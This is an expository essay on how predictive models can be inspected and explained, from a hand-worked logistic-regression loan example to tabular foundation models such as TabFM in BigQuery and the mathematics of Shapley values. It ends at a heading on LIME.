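# Inspecting Predictive Models as They Become Easier to Use

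## What it means to inspect a predictive model

A predictive model is a rule that uses data about a new case to estimate an outcome that nobody knows yet. Usually a computer has learned the rule from past cases with known outcomes. Lenders use such models to estimate whether a borrower will repay, hospitals use them to estimate a patient's risk of death, and judges in some countries consult them before granting bail. The estimate informs a decision about a person, who may have good reason to ask how the model produced it.

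Building a model of this kind once took a statistician, and the result was often short enough to print on a page. Software now does much of the building, and with a tabular foundation model (a large network already trained on many other tables), a user can get predictions from one database command. Nobody can read such a network the way they would read a printed formula. The easiest way to see exactly what has become harder is to start with a model small enough to work through on paper.

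### A loan formula to work through by hand

Suppose a lender estimates the risk of default from two facts about each applicant:

log-odds of default = −2 + 0.8 × missed payments − 0.5 × income in tens of thousands

The odds of default are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Statisticians call a model of this form a logistic regression. They work in log-odds because a sum can be any number, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. The formula 1 / (1 + e^−*x*) converts log-odds *x* back to a probability.

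An applicant with two missed payments and an income of 30,000 has a sum of −2 + 1.6 − 1.5 = −1.9. Her predicted risk is 1 / (1 + e^1.9) = 0.13, or 13%. The lender's limit is 10%, so the lender refuses her.

Anyone can check this with a pocket calculator. If the lender's records are wrong and she missed only one payment, the sum falls to −2.7 and the risk to about 6%, which means she was refused the loan because of the mistake. She can also see that her place of birth played no direct part, because the formula has no term for it. The weights are also easy to interpret. Each missed payment multiplies the odds of default by about 2.2, and each extra 10,000 of income cuts them by about 39%.

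A person can follow this whole calculation and still be unable to say whether 0.8 and −0.5 are good weights, though she knows which number to question. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) warns that the weights of such a formula can change with the choice of inputs. Vaccination may be associated with a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. The 0.8 might likewise shrink if the lender added a column for existing debts. The example resembles commercial practice. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, reported in 2011 that it trained its credit models with logistic regression, and Lipton notes that the company gave interpretability as a reason.

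A neural network with five million weights could replace the formula and also return 13% for this applicant. Every step would still be arithmetic. A clerk doing one multiplication a second, day and night, could reproduce the figure in about two months but would learn almost nothing about why it is 13%. No single weight stands for missed payments or income. Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that the weights interact nonlinearly, so the effect of one depends on many others. Networks also form internal representations of abstract properties that do not line up with individual weights, so even a complete list of the weights can leave out what would explain the result.

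Lipton suggests a strict test of readability: a person should be able to take the input and the weights and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Whether a model passes depends more on its size than its type. A formula with thousands of terms or a very deep decision tree can fail, while a compact neural network can pass. A *readable model* is one that passes this test, and much of the literature calls such models "inherently interpretable". An *opaque model* is one whose calculation a person cannot follow because it is secret, too complex, or both.

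*Inspectability* is broader than readability. It is how far a person with a given level of access and skill can find out how a model reaches its predictions and check them. Zednik, following the philosopher Paul Humphreys, likewise treats opacity as relative to a person. A system is opaque to somebody at a given time if they do not know the elements that would explain its behaviour. The loan formula, for example, is transparent to the statistician who fitted it but opaque to an applicant who has never seen it.

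Whether a person can inspect a predictive model depends partly on how much they would have to read. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a method that predicts by weighting past cases, so a lender could in principle point to the earlier borrowers behind a refusal. The paper measures inspectability by the perplexity of those weights, exp(−Σ *w* log *w*), which is the effective number of cases behind a prediction. If five past borrowers each carry a fifth of the weight, the perplexity is 5, and a loan officer can look up all five. If ten thousand carry equal weight, the perplexity is 10,000, and no one will read that many files, even though the mechanism is just as open.

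### Three sources of opacity

In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) distinguishes three reasons people cannot see how a model works: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical skill, and the nature and scale of machine learning. These reasons call for different remedies.

Secrecy can make even the simplest model opaque. An applicant cannot inspect a loan formula with only three numbers if the lender keeps it secret. The lender can fix this by disclosing the formula to the public or to an auditor who promises confidentiality. The obstacles to disclosure are commercial and legal rather than scientific.

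Publishing the formula would still not help an applicant who has never heard of log-odds. She would need training or someone to explain it. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) proposes similar help for medical patients. He thinks it is a mistake to give them charts and statistical summaries of a model's output, and would instead have the clinician act as mediator or the consent form include general information about the model.

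Complexity can keep a model opaque even when nothing about it is secret and the people inspecting it are skilled. If the lender posted all five million weights online and hired the best engineers available, they still couldn't explain in terms of the weights why the answer was 13%. The options are to use a readable model in the first place or to study the opaque one indirectly. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), following the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, distinguishes complexity, which makes a model opaque to everyone, from ownership, which makes it opaque only to people without access.

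In practice, a model can be opaque for more than one reason. *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (Sullivan, 2022) gives two reasons for the opacity of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate the risk that an offender will commit another crime. The company that makes it will not disclose the algorithm, and the algorithm relies on machine learning. A court order to publish the algorithm would end the secrecy but not the opacity that comes from machine learning.

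### Who inspects, and what they want to know

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) lists six roles people can have in relation to a model, including the bank employee who enters the data and the past borrowers whose records were used to train it. Three parties matter most for inspection.

The **builder** makes or maintains the model and wants it to work better. When the model rates good customers as bad risks, the builder has to find which part of the calculation causes the error and change it. In-house teams usually have the weights, training data and training code they need to do this, at least in principle.

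An **outside auditor** checks the model against a standard, such as a law or the maker's own claims. In the loan case, the auditor might ask whether the model has learned to treat a foreign place of birth as a sign of risk. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) distinguish auditors hired by the company from those who are not, such as regulators, journalists and non-profit organisations. This difference affects how much of the system they can see. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) report that trusted third-party auditors typically receive partial access and regulators partial or full access, while independent researchers can only use the system from outside.

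The **affected person** wants to know why the lender refused her so that she can contest the refusal or do something to change it. She generally has the least information: one application, one answer, and perhaps a letter. Some laws give her a right to an explanation, though lawyers disagree about how much it covers.

These interests can clash. Tomsett and colleagues mention the lender's worry that applicants who understand a model will game it, and Lipton gives a real example from credit scoring. Borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits without changing their spending, which makes them no more able to repay. The worry is reasonable for inputs like the debt ratio, but much less so for the loan formula, where an applicant who tries to improve her result by paying her bills on time is doing what the lender wants.

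### Kinds of access

What an inspector can find out depends heavily on what he or she can get hold of. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define four kinds of access, which look like this for the loan model:

| Access | What the inspector gets | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the inspector's own choosing | Enter invented applicants and note each answer |
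| Grey-box | Some internal information as well | See the 13% where the system normally returns only "refuse" |
| White-box | All weights and internal values, and the ability to retrain the model further | Read off −2, 0.8 and −0.5 |
| Outside-the-box | Data, code, documents and results of internal tests | See which past loans the weights came from |

By this definition the refused applicant does not have even black-box access, because she cannot try out other inputs.

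Definitions of white-box access differ on whether it includes the training data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes the data, whereas Cen and Alur say that white-box access normally comes without it. It is more useful to distinguish weights from records, as Casper and colleagues do, because a lender could hand over a file of weights with no record of where they came from. When an auditor reports having had "white-box access", readers therefore need to ask whether that included the data.

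*AI Forensics* also defines access by what a party can obtain, regardless of its job title. This matters for builders because a bank that rents its model from a supplier may be responsible for every refusal but have only the logs of the model's inputs and outputs.

### Four ways of inspecting

**Reading the model** means following its calculation, as with the loan formula. It requires white-box access and a model small enough to read, and it can reveal faults in a model that scores well. Sullivan recounts the best-known case. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send the others home. An opaque neural network gave the most accurate predictions, but a readable set of rules trained on the same data included the rule that patients with asthma had a very low risk of death. Their risk was low because hospitals put them straight into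 intensive care. If hospitals had sent them home because of the prediction, they would have lost the treatment that kept them alive. The researchers kept the network out of use because they inferred that it had probably learned something similar, though they had not found the asthma rule inside it.

**Explaining one prediction** is a narrower task. For the loan formula, the explanation is the sum itself, in which missed payments added 1.6 and income took away 1.5. A network needs a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate method produces after the fact. LIME, a widely used method, fits a small readable model to the network's behaviour around a single case. If the network predicts flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against. Other methods divide the prediction among the inputs (Shapley values) or state what change in the input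 would have reversed the decision (counterfactual explanations). With any of these methods, the explanation's *faithfulness* is in question, meaning the degree to which it matches what the model actually computes. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, stress that a post-hoc explanation only approximates the model, so a doctor who receives one has to be unsure about the explanation as well as the model.

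**Reading the documents** requires outside-the-box access. The documents range from a *model card*, a short standard document on what a model is for, how its makers built and tested it and where it fails, to complete training records. They can reveal choices that are hard to guess from the outputs. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, which around 2017 began giving emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like" when ranking posts in its news feed. Its own data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Someone who had read the training objective earlier could at least have asked the company to justify the factor of five. But documents cannot establish how the finished model treats a given applicant, because they describe how the model was made, and the same data can yield models that differ widely in accuracy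 and fairness, depending on settings and starting values.

**Testing behaviour** does address the finished model, and it requires only black-box access. The auditor enters pairs of invented applicants who differ only in place of birth and compares the results. Cen and Alur liken this to crash-testing a car rather than inspecting every component. The same test works on a three-number formula and on a network of any size, which is very useful when builders keep changing their models. Its weakness is that the result holds only for the conditions tested. Grote cites a 2021 study of networks that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of them relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders, which may not help at another hospital.

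Some philosophers nevertheless hold that proven reliability can make opacity acceptable. Durán (2025) argues in *Beyond transparency* that a reliable process justifies belief in its output even if no one can see how it works, provided that sound methods and expert scrutiny support it as well as a high score. Alex John London adds that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. Grote replies that success in a drug trial carries over to new patients better than a model's test score carries over to a new clinic. Hatherley and colleagues reply that accuracy helps patients only if doctors interpret the output well and act on it. For Sullivan, whether opacity is acceptable depends on how much independent evidence links the model's patterns to the world, and in the pneumonia case there was too little.

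## How predictive tools became easier to use and harder to inspect

The pneumonia researchers could compare readable rules with a neural network because they had trained both. In newer tools, the software often selects the type of model for the user. The tools fall into four stages: regression built by hand, boosted trees, AutoML (automated machine learning) and tabular foundation models. All four are still in use, and the lender in the loan example could pick any of them.

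### From regression to AutoML

To build the loan formula, an analyst decides which columns to use and in what form. She might count missed payments over one year or five, and she must decide how to handle applicants who left their income blank. The computer then finds the weights that best fit the past loans. The lender then has three numbers and, if the analyst kept it, the code that prepared the data.

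Statistical software can also show how well the data support each number. Google Cloud's *BigQuery Explainable AI overview*, a guide for users of its BigQuery database service, lists a function that returns a standard error and a p-value for every regression weight. The standard error indicates how much the 0.8 for missed payments would probably shift with a different sample of loans, which helps an auditor judge how reliable the weight is. According to the guide, a column's Shapley value in such a model is its weight times its standardised value.

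A boosted-tree model makes a prediction by adding up the numbers from many small decision trees. Each tree puts an applicant through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether income is below 25,000, and ends in a number. Boosting fits one tree, then fits another to the errors that remain, and repeats this step, often for hundreds of rounds. Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues (2026), in *TabFM*, attribute the success of tree models to splits that can handle mixed column types, missing entries and irregular scales. In regression, the analyst had to deal with these herself.

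The user still has to set the number and depth of the trees and construct useful new columns from the old ones. *Introducing TabFM* (Kong and Das, 2026) says that data scientists spend "countless hours" on this with XGBoost, the best-known boosting program. These tasks are real, though Kong and Das had a reason to stress the drudgery because they were announcing a replacement for XGBoost.

The lender ends up with a file of five hundred trees. Anyone can read one tree, but nobody can keep all five hundred in mind and explain why their sum is 13%. The model is opaque by the readability test used for the loan formula, but its structure allows some exact calculations. Google Cloud's guide lists Tree SHAP, an algorithm that computes exact Shapley values for tree models, and a score for how useful each column was when the program built the trees.

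AutoML software automates the choice of model and settings. *The Technological Emergence of AutoML* (Scriven, Kedziora and colleagues, 2022) traces AutoML's rise to progress on choosing an algorithm and its settings together. The lender supplies a table of past loans, the name of the outcome column and a time limit. The software holds back some of the loans, trains a candidate model on the rest and scores it on the loans it held back. Many systems then use Bayesian optimisation to estimate, from the scores so far, which untried settings look promising, and they test those next.

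Many AutoML systems keep several of the candidate models. AutoGluon, a widely used open-source program, trains copies of a model on different parts of the data and averages their predictions. It also stacks models in layers, so that later models take the predictions of earlier ones as inputs. An inspector would have to go through every layer to trace one applicant's 13% back to her income.

The search can leave a better record than an analyst working by hand would. Google Cloud's *Tabular Workflow for End-to-End AutoML* describes an interface that displays the transformed tables, the model designs that the software evaluated and the logs. The refused applicant benefits less, because Google Cloud's guide to BigQuery explanations lists a function for AutoML models that gives each column's overall influence across many cases, but none that explains a single prediction.

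*A Multivocal Literature Review on the Benefits and Limitations* (Azevedo, Quaranta and colleagues, 2024) collects reports on AutoML tools from 162 academic and trade sources. It identifies 18 benefits and 25 limitations, including barriers to transparency, and concludes that the tools still need skilled users.

### How TabFM makes a prediction

Google announced TabFM, its tabular foundation model, on 30 June 2026. Suppose the lender has 10,000 past loans with known outcomes and one new applicant. With XGBoost or AutoML, the lender would first train a model on the loans. With TabFM, it passes the labelled loans and the unlabelled applicant to the network in a single prompt. The network predicts from the labelled examples without changing its weights, which is called *in-context learning*.

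Most of the network's computation is attention, which computes weighted averages. The network turns each item, such as a borrower's row, into three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one item's query with every item's key and turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1, giving more weight to items whose keys match the query. It then averages the values with those weights. In symbols, the output is softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*)*V*, where *d* is the length of a key.

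Kong and colleagues describe the rest of the calculation, which for the loan table runs like this:

1. The network turns each cell into a list of 128 numbers. It feeds the cell's value through sine and cosine waves of 32 frequencies, separates numbers from categories, and mixes in the values of two nearby columns. For past loans it also adds a code for the outcome.
2. Attention runs down each column, relating the applicant's income of 30,000 to the incomes of past borrowers. The network does this through 256 summary vectors, because comparing every pair of rows in every column would take too long.
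3. Attention runs across each row, so that a low income can combine with two missed payments. The column and row steps then repeat.
4. Eight summary vectors gather up each row. Joined together they give one vector of 1,024 numbers per borrower.
5. A transformer (a network built from layers of attention) with 24 layers processes these vectors. The past loans attend to one another, and the applicant's vector attends only to the past loans. A small final network converts her vector into a probability of default.

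TabFM does all of this in one pass through the network. It has about 409 million weights, 403 million of them in the 24-layer transformer. The clerk who needed two months for a network of five million weights would need about 13 years to use each of TabFM's weights once, and TabFM reuses them for every row.

The weights come from pretraining on hundreds of millions of synthetic tables. A program draws a random structural causal model, a set of variables in which some are functions of others, and generates a table from it. It then hides the outcomes of some rows and adjusts the weights so that the network predicts them better. After enough tables, the network approximates *p*(*y* | *x*, *D*), the probability of an outcome *y* given the applicant's data *x* and the table *D* of past loans. This is roughly the average of the forecasts from every process that might have produced the table.

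TabFM's pretraining tables contained no real borrowers, so they cannot hold a record of past discrimination in lending. An auditor who found such a pattern would have to trace it to the lender's own table or to the way the network generalises. Google Research's *TabFM 1.0.0 (PyTorch)*, the model card for the downloadable version, warns that nobody has fully characterised the model's performance on particular real-world domains or minority groups. It tells users to test the model on their own held-out data before any high-stakes use.

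Someone used to the loan formula would be surprised that TabFM ignores column names and is sensitive to column order. *TabFM-Auto* (Fu, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a column headed "systolic_bp", for blood pressure, which the network treats the same as an anonymous column "X_17". The network therefore has no way to identify a blood pressure of 0 as a measurement that nobody took. Kong and colleagues report the sensitivity to column order, although Kong and Das point out that swapping two columns leaves the meaning of a table unchanged. A lender could in principle get a different risk for the same applicant by moving the income column. An extended version, TabFM+, averages over 32 variants of the table, many with the columns shuffled.

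Another foundation model ends in a step that looks more open to inspection. In Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the technical report on a competing model, the final step of a classification is a weighted vote among the past cases:

*p* = (1/*H*) Σ*ₕ* Σ*ₙ* α*ₕₙ* *yₙ*

Here *yₙ* is the outcome of past loan *n*, α*ₕₙ* is the weight that loan receives, and *H* is the number of parallel sets of weights. If defaulted loans hold 13% of the total weight, the vote gives a 13% risk. An inspector with the weights could list the loans that counted most, but couldn't tell from the list why the network gave them the most weight, because the α values depend on vectors that have passed through all the earlier layers. With a million past loans, which TabPFN-3 can handle, the list might also be too long to read.

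### One SQL statement

Sethi and Cheng (2026), in *Introducing TabFM in BigQuery*, announced on 1 September 2026 that customers could use TabFM inside the database service, as a preview. SQL is the standard language for database queries. Following the syntax in Google Cloud's *The AI.PREDICT function*, the lender's whole program might read:

```sql
SELECT *
FROM AI.PREDICT(
  TABLE bank.past_loans,
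  TABLE bank.new_applicants,
  label_col => 'defaulted');
```

The result is a table with a predicted label for each applicant and a probability for each possible label. BigQuery automatically fills in or encodes missing values and categories. It also uses the type of the outcome column to choose between classification and regression, a choice that an analyst setting up a logistic regression would have made herself. If the lender stores defaults as true or false, it gets probabilities. But if it stores them as the whole numbers 1 and 0, the function treats the task as regression and, according to Google Cloud's description, returns one predicted number of the same type, with no probabilities.

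BigQuery also samples the past loans when the table is large. Sethi and Cheng call the sampling "intelligent" but do not describe how it selects rows, and the output has no column identifying the rows used. The refused applicant could not tell from it whether borrowers like her were in the sample. The function accepts two tables and the name of the outcome column, with no option for a model version or an explanation. By default, it handles at most 20 data columns per case and ten possible labels.

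Sethi and Cheng advise customers to choose a traditional model such as XGBoost if they need to know which columns contributed most to a prediction. Google Cloud's *BigQuery release notes* up to 10 September list no explanation feature for TabFM. Neither does the AI.PREDICT reference page, which dates from before a price change due on 30 October. The advice therefore seems to have applied through the first weeks of the preview, though Google may have added an explanation feature since.

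This advice concerns the built-in features of one product, and a customer can still test the model's behaviour. An analyst could run the place-of-birth test by adding the paired rows to the table of new applicants. Each new row attends only to the past loans, so the invented applicants do not affect TabFM's predictions for the real ones. With one more statement, the analyst can use AI.EVALUATE to measure accuracy on cases with known outcomes. BigQuery therefore makes testing the model's behaviour about as easy as getting a prediction, but the customer still cannot read the model or explain a single refusal.

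### What connects ease to opacity

Tools that are easier to use are harder to inspect partly because the vendor makes choices that the user used to make. If some applicants left their income blank, the regression analyst might drop them or fill in an average, and her code would record which. TabPFN-3 adds a marker to each empty cell, so leaving the box blank can itself count for or against an applicant. When a table has more than 100,000 rows, the software also uses a small tree model, fitted to part of the data, to select which columns to focus on. These choices may be sensible, and Prior Labs describes them in its report, but a bank employee who has only called the function may not know they were made.

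A second change is that the lender no longer ends up with weights fitted to its own loans. tidymodels, a collection of packages for the statistical language R, offers TabPFN through the same "fit" command as ordinary models, but according to its documentation, fitting only takes in the training data and updates no weights. The same weights that predict loan defaults could predict the body mass of penguins, which is Google's example for AI.PREDICT. The lender's rule exists only as a combination of the general network, the table of past loans and whatever sample the software drew from that table.

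This makes an old decision harder to reconstruct. To check a refusal a year later, an auditor of the loan formula needs only the three weights and the application. With TabFM, she also needs the table as it stood on the day of the refusal, because adding new loans can change the predictions without retraining. Sethi and Cheng present this property as an advantage for businesses whose data change often. *From Big Time Series Forecasting to Foundation Models for Structured Data* (Zhang, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) describes the general shift as one from training a model for each task to "context construction plus inference". If that description is right, a lender has to keep the context, such as the loan table, for inspectors.

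Models have also grown, though not steadily. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the first version of TabPFN has 26 million weights and the second version's classification model has only 7 million, although the second could handle ten times as many rows. TabPFN-3 has over 50 million weights and TabPFN-3.5 has 220 million. The drop to 7 million did not make the model easier to read, because a person cannot follow that many weights either. Growth matters more when a model goes from three numbers, or a single short tree, to a network of any size.

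An online service can change without the customer doing anything. According to Google Cloud's release notes, BigQuery updates automatically and customers cannot go back to an earlier release. Customers can choose which version of XGBoost they train with, and Google Cloud keeps old versions of its AutoML workflows available so that users can stay with one, but AI.PREDICT has no equivalent setting.

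The name "TabFM" already refers to more than one network. *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour* (2026) examines the downloadable version 1.0.0, which compresses each row into 2,048 numbers, whereas the version Kong and colleagues describe uses 1,024. Google's reference page for AI.PREDICT does not specify a version. Nothing suggests that Google has replaced the model behind the function since launch. If it did so unannounced, a customer could notice only by rerunning an old query on a saved copy of the data. Even then, a different result might come from a new sample of past loans rather than a new model.

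Finally, easier tools reach people with less training. Kong and Das promised a command with "no ML expertise required", and by 8 September BigQuery's chat assistant could use AI.PREDICT to answer questions in plain language. A loan officer can now ask which applicants are likely to default without writing any SQL. Google Cloud's *Conversational analytics overview* cautions that answers can be less accurate when users query a data source directly instead of through a data agent set up with context and instructions. A person who has never heard of regression is unlikely to notice that the column of ones and zeros has produced the wrong kind of prediction. This is Burrell's opacity from lack of skill, which affects that user but doesn't make the model harder for an expert to examine.

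### Does ease of use cause opacity?

If convenience itself made models opaque, it would be difficult to find a convenient way to fit a readable one. But R has long had a command that fits the loan formula in a single line:

```r
glm(defaulted ~ missed_payments + income, binomial, past_loans)
```

BigQuery can also fit a logistic regression with one statement, and a second statement returns the weights and their standard errors. Boosted trees were already opaque when using them still took hours of skilled work, so the loss of readability came before most of the gain in ease. This history fits poorly with the simple claim that predictive tools became harder to inspect as they became easier to use.

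It is more plausible that the particular kind of ease TabFM is meant to offer seems to bring opacity with it. The one-line regression is easy to run, but somebody still has to choose good columns and decide how to treat missing values, curved relationships and combinations of columns. TabFM is meant to spare the user that work on almost any table and still predict accurately. A single network with fixed weights can do this only if it already contains a procedure general enough for tables about loans, penguins and much else, and nobody knows how to write such a procedure on a page. Benchmarks can help to answer the separate question of how much accuracy a lender would lose by using the regression instead.

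*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) uses a foundation model to help build a linear rule for each loan applicant. The method first fits one linear model to the whole table. It then uses the foundation model's internal vectors to find similar past borrowers, and fits a second linear model to the first model's errors on them. Adding the two sets of weights gives the applicant's rule. For example, the first model might add 0.8 for each missed payment, and the second might raise this to 0.9 for borrowers like her. She could check the sum with a calculator, but not why the foundation model picked those borrowers as similar.

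A simpler way to keep AutoML's models readable is to limit the search. Scriven and colleagues note that a need for interpretability may restrict the set of models the software searches. A lender, for example, could have the software try a thousand short scorecards and keep the best.

Explanations have also become easier to get. MySQL, a widely used database system, has built-in routines that explain its models' predictions, and BigQuery has a similar function for regressions and boosted trees. The remaining obstacle is computation. According to MySQL's manual, explaining the predictions for a whole table is even more demanding than making them, and the manual recommends batches of 10 to 100 rows.

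Shapley values take even more computation with foundation models. A Shapley value averages a column's effect over every order in which the columns could enter, and 20 columns have about a million possible subsets. Practical methods test only some of these subsets, but each test requires another prediction from the network. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the standard method too slow for interactive work and proposes ShapPFN, a foundation model trained to return a prediction and its Shapley values in the same pass. Prior Labs instead stores the calculations on the past cases so that the network need not repeat them for every test. It reports that this makes Shapley values for TabPFN-3 up to 120 times faster to compute. These advances weaken the idea that a tool must be either quick or explainable, but they don't settle whether the explanations are faithful.

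Vendors also publish some of their networks. Anyone can download TabFM 1.0.0 and inspect all its weights, a form of white-box access that commercial scorecards rarely allow. But the licence prohibits commercial use, so a researcher studying the public copy and a bank paying for BigQuery may be using different versions. Prior Labs also releases the weights of TabPFN-3.5 but provides its most accurate variant, Thinking, through its own online service.

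Several of the obstacles in BigQuery are therefore product decisions. Google could return the list of sampled loans, or let customers name a model version, without making the SQL statement harder to use. These changes wouldn't make 409 million weights readable, but they would let an auditor repeat the prediction she was checking.

### Agents that build models on request

By 2026 a user could also ask an AI agent, a language model that writes and runs code, to build the predictive model. This is even easier than writing SQL, yet some agents produce more that a person can read. Fu and colleagues asked coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, to improve TabFM's predictions without changing its weights. An agent receives the table with its column names and a description of the task, then writes Python code to clean the data, construct new columns, select past cases and adjust the final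 predictions. It tests each version on held-out parts of the training data and revises the code, for up to 96 versions or six hours.

On a dataset about noise from aircraft wing sections, an agent recognised the physical quantities from the column headings and added a standard ratio from acoustics, the Strouhal number, which is frequency times thickness divided by air speed. The typical prediction error fell from 1.073 to 0.888. An engineer can quickly check that line of code, though the network that uses the new column remains opaque. Analysts using TabFM no longer made this kind of choice themselves, but the agent's code puts it in writing again.

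Such code can also contain details that an inspector would want to know. For a dataset on employees' requests for access to company systems, an agent created 53 new columns of counts, such as the number of different resources under each manager, and it counted past and new cases together. If a lending model were designed this way, an applicant's predicted risk could depend on who else applied in the same batch. An auditor could see this by reading the code, but might never discover it by submitting invented applicants one at a time.

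Other agents build models from a wider range of parts. *NeurIDA* (Zeng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a database system that turns a plain-language request into a prediction task, assembles a model from a pool of components and has language models write a report on the results. A fluent report is not evidence of how the model computed its answer, so a reader would have to check that the report is faithful to the model, as with any after-the-fact explanation. *EvoDS* (2026), a data-science agent, has tools ranging from logistic regression to several kinds of boosted tree. A lender could ask such an agent for a logistic regression and get a readable model with no more effort than an opaque one.

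## Mathematical results on explaining a model from its outputs

A lender that uses an opaque model still has to tell a refused applicant why it refused her. Post-hoc methods run the model on altered versions of her application and condense the predictions into a few numbers or a sentence. This makes a large model's behaviour readable but discards information, and several theorems establish what nobody can recover from the summary.

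### Dividing a prediction with Shapley values

Suppose an opaque loan model uses two facts about an applicant, A and B. It estimates her risk of default at 0.20 with neither fact, 0.30 with A alone, 0.40 with B alone and 0.80 with both. An explanation has to divide the 0.60 increase between the two facts.

The difficulty is that A's effect depends on what the model already knows. If A comes first, it raises the risk from 0.20 to 0.30, which is 0.10. If A comes after B, it raises the risk from 0.40 to 0.80, which is 0.40. The Shapley value is the average over the two orders, so A gets 0.25. B adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes second, so it gets 0.35. For any number of columns *M*, the value of column *j* is

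φ*ⱼ* = Σ*ₛ* [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other columns, and *v*(*S*) is the prediction when only the columns in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the columns in which exactly the columns in *S* come before *j*.

The formula comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for sharing a joint payoff among players. It is the only formula that meets the four conditions listed in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026). The shares must add up to the joint payoff, players who always contribute equally must get equal shares, and a player who never changes the payoff must get nothing. Finally, when games are combined in a weighted sum, each player's share must be the same weighted sum of that player's shares in the separate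 games.

These conditions do not preserve the way the facts work together. On their own, A adds 0.10 and B adds 0.20. The remaining 0.30 comes only from their combination, and the formula gives half of it to each fact, so their Shapley values are 0.25 and 0.35. A model with risks of 0.20, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.80 has the same Shapley values but no combined effect. A loan officer therefore cannot work out from the explanation how risky the applicant looks on B alone without knowing which of the two models the bank is using.

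### What to do about missing facts

Most models cannot make a prediction with a column left out, so the software has to substitute other values for it. SHAP, the most widely used way of applying Shapley values to predictive models, has several versions that choose these values differently. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares three of them.

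The choice can change the answer even for a trivial model. Suppose a model gives a risk of 0.30 to anyone with a low income and 0.10 to anyone with a high income, and ignores where they live. Half the borrowers have low incomes and all of these live in the north of the city, while everyone with a high income lives in the south. For an applicant from the north with a low income, the three versions give these values:

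| Version | What replaces a missing fact | Income | District |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The value of one reference applicant, here a southerner with a high income | 0.20 | 0 |
| Interventional | Values drawn from all borrowers, regardless of the known facts | 0.10 | 0 |
| Conditional | Values from borrowers who share the known facts | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In the conditional version, district gets half the credit because knowing that someone lives in the north is enough to infer a low income. An auditor checking for discrimination by district could therefore correctly report either zero or 0.05. *ExplainerPFN* (Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) uses an existing distinction between explanations that are "true to the model" and those that are "true to the data". The zero is true to the model, whose formula has no term for district. The 0.05 is true to the data and reflects a pattern that matters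 to people in the north, whatever the formula contains.

Popular programs usually compute the interventional version, which runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as a southerner with a low income. The model's behaviour on these combinations may be arbitrary. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, constructed an extreme case in which the model has two inputs and all the data lie on a ring. The predictions on the ring clearly depend on the first input, yet its Shapley value is zero at every point of the ring, because the model's values off the ring cancel that input's effect.

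This matters because scientists often average the size of a column's SHAP values over many cases and drop the columns with low averages. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also proved that a small average does justify dropping a column if scientists shuffle each column of the table separately before computing the values. This holds even for KernelSHAP, the standard approximation, however far its values are from the true ones. The guarantee applies to dropping a column from a model, not to explaining a single refusal.

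### Why exact values are hard to compute

Each extra column doubles the number of sets of known facts, so KernelSHAP tests only a sample of those sets and estimates the values with a weighted regression. Marzouk and colleagues note that such approximations scale better but lack formal guarantees.

For some models, an algorithm can compute SHAP values without going through all the sets. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved that if the columns are statistically independent, computing SHAP values is exactly as hard as computing the model's average prediction. The average prediction is easy to compute for linear regression and decision trees. For logistic regression and for neural networks with a common type of unit, computing it is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions to problems that may have exponentially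 many. No known algorithm solves #P-hard problems in time that grows only as a power of their size.

The result applies even to readable models, so a model can be hard to explain in this sense without being opaque. If the loan formula had hundreds of columns, dividing the 13% risk exactly among them would be #P-hard in general. Dividing the log-odds instead is trivial, because each column's interventional value is its weight times the applicant's distance from the average.

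Marzouk and colleagues extended the analysis to the other versions of SHAP. For a model that adds up the scores of its trees, the interventional version is tractable, but the conditional version is hard when it uses the actual table of past cases. Tree SHAP is therefore exact only for some versions. If the trees decide by majority vote instead, all three versions are hard. For the neural networks they studied, even the baseline version, which needs only one reference applicant, is hard.

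These theorems concern the worst case in a class of models, so particular networks may still be easy. For example, *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) proves that SHAP is tractable for tensor trains, which compute a function by multiplying a chain of small arrays of numbers, and gives finer bounds for some families of neural networks. The tractability result does not extend to tensor networks in general, where the arrays can be connected in any pattern. Better approximations also help in practice, and Olsen and Christensen use a tabular foundation model to make them, but computing SHAP values faster does not change what the values mean.

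### LIME as a local straight line

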